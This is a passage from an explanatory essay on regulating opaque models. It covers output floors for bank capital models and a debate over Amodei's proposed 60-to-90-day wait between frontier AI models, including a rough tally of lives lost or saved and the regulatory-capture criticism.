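Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little. They suggest allowing opaque models only for certain kinds of loan, or applying a stricter *output floor*, a minimum set as a share of what a standard formula requires. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, sets the normal floor at 72.5%. If the standard formula requires €100 million and the bank's model produces a figure of €60 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. With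 a hypothetical floor of 85%, it would have to hold €85 million. The higher floor would limit the damage a bad model could do while still letting the bank gain something from a better one.

The paper does not estimate how much banks or their customers would gain from this proposal. It also mentions a view among Canadian regulators and researchers that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. If a complex model does not predict better for a particular bank's loans, the comparison with simpler models should show this, and the bank would not need the exemption.

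### Pacing the most capable models

Rules for the most capable AI models raise the same problem with much higher stakes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that people should understand such systems before they become extremely powerful. He hoped that by 2027 researchers could reliably detect most of a model's problems by examining its internals. Because the science was too immature, he did not propose banning models that failed such an examination. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, and he supported limits on chip exports to China partly because they could give researchers more time.

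Amodei's plan of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further but relies less on explanation. It would require the leading companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company that produced a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

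None of these measures requires a full explanation of a model, so the plan is more practical than a rule like the Lords committee's. Anthropic's own interpretability team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, so a law that required a full explanation before release would currently amount to a ban.

The number of lives the wait would lose is very uncertain. If the next model would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, and a 90-day wait delayed them all by 90 days, about 2,500 more people would die. The real figure could be much lower, because companies could apparently still use the new model for other work during the wait, or because clinical trials might take most of that time anyway. But if the wait helped to prevent a disaster that would kill ten million people, reducing the chance of that disaster by one in 4,000 would save 2,500 lives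 on average, enough to offset those deaths. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small for an event that has never happened.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance more easily. A $50 million bill for audits is 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. A rule that covers only the most expensive models would spare most small companies but could still protect the current leaders from the next serious challenger.

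Amodei's company could benefit from such rules, and Sacks speaks for an administration that opposes strict regulation, so neither is a neutral judge of the rules' drawbacks. The charge of capture also doesn't settle whether the wait would make anyone safer. Outside evaluators could partly test this by recording which serious problems they find during each wait and whether the company had already found them. If they kept finding nothing new, the case for a 90-day wait would weaken, although they could still miss a rare fault.
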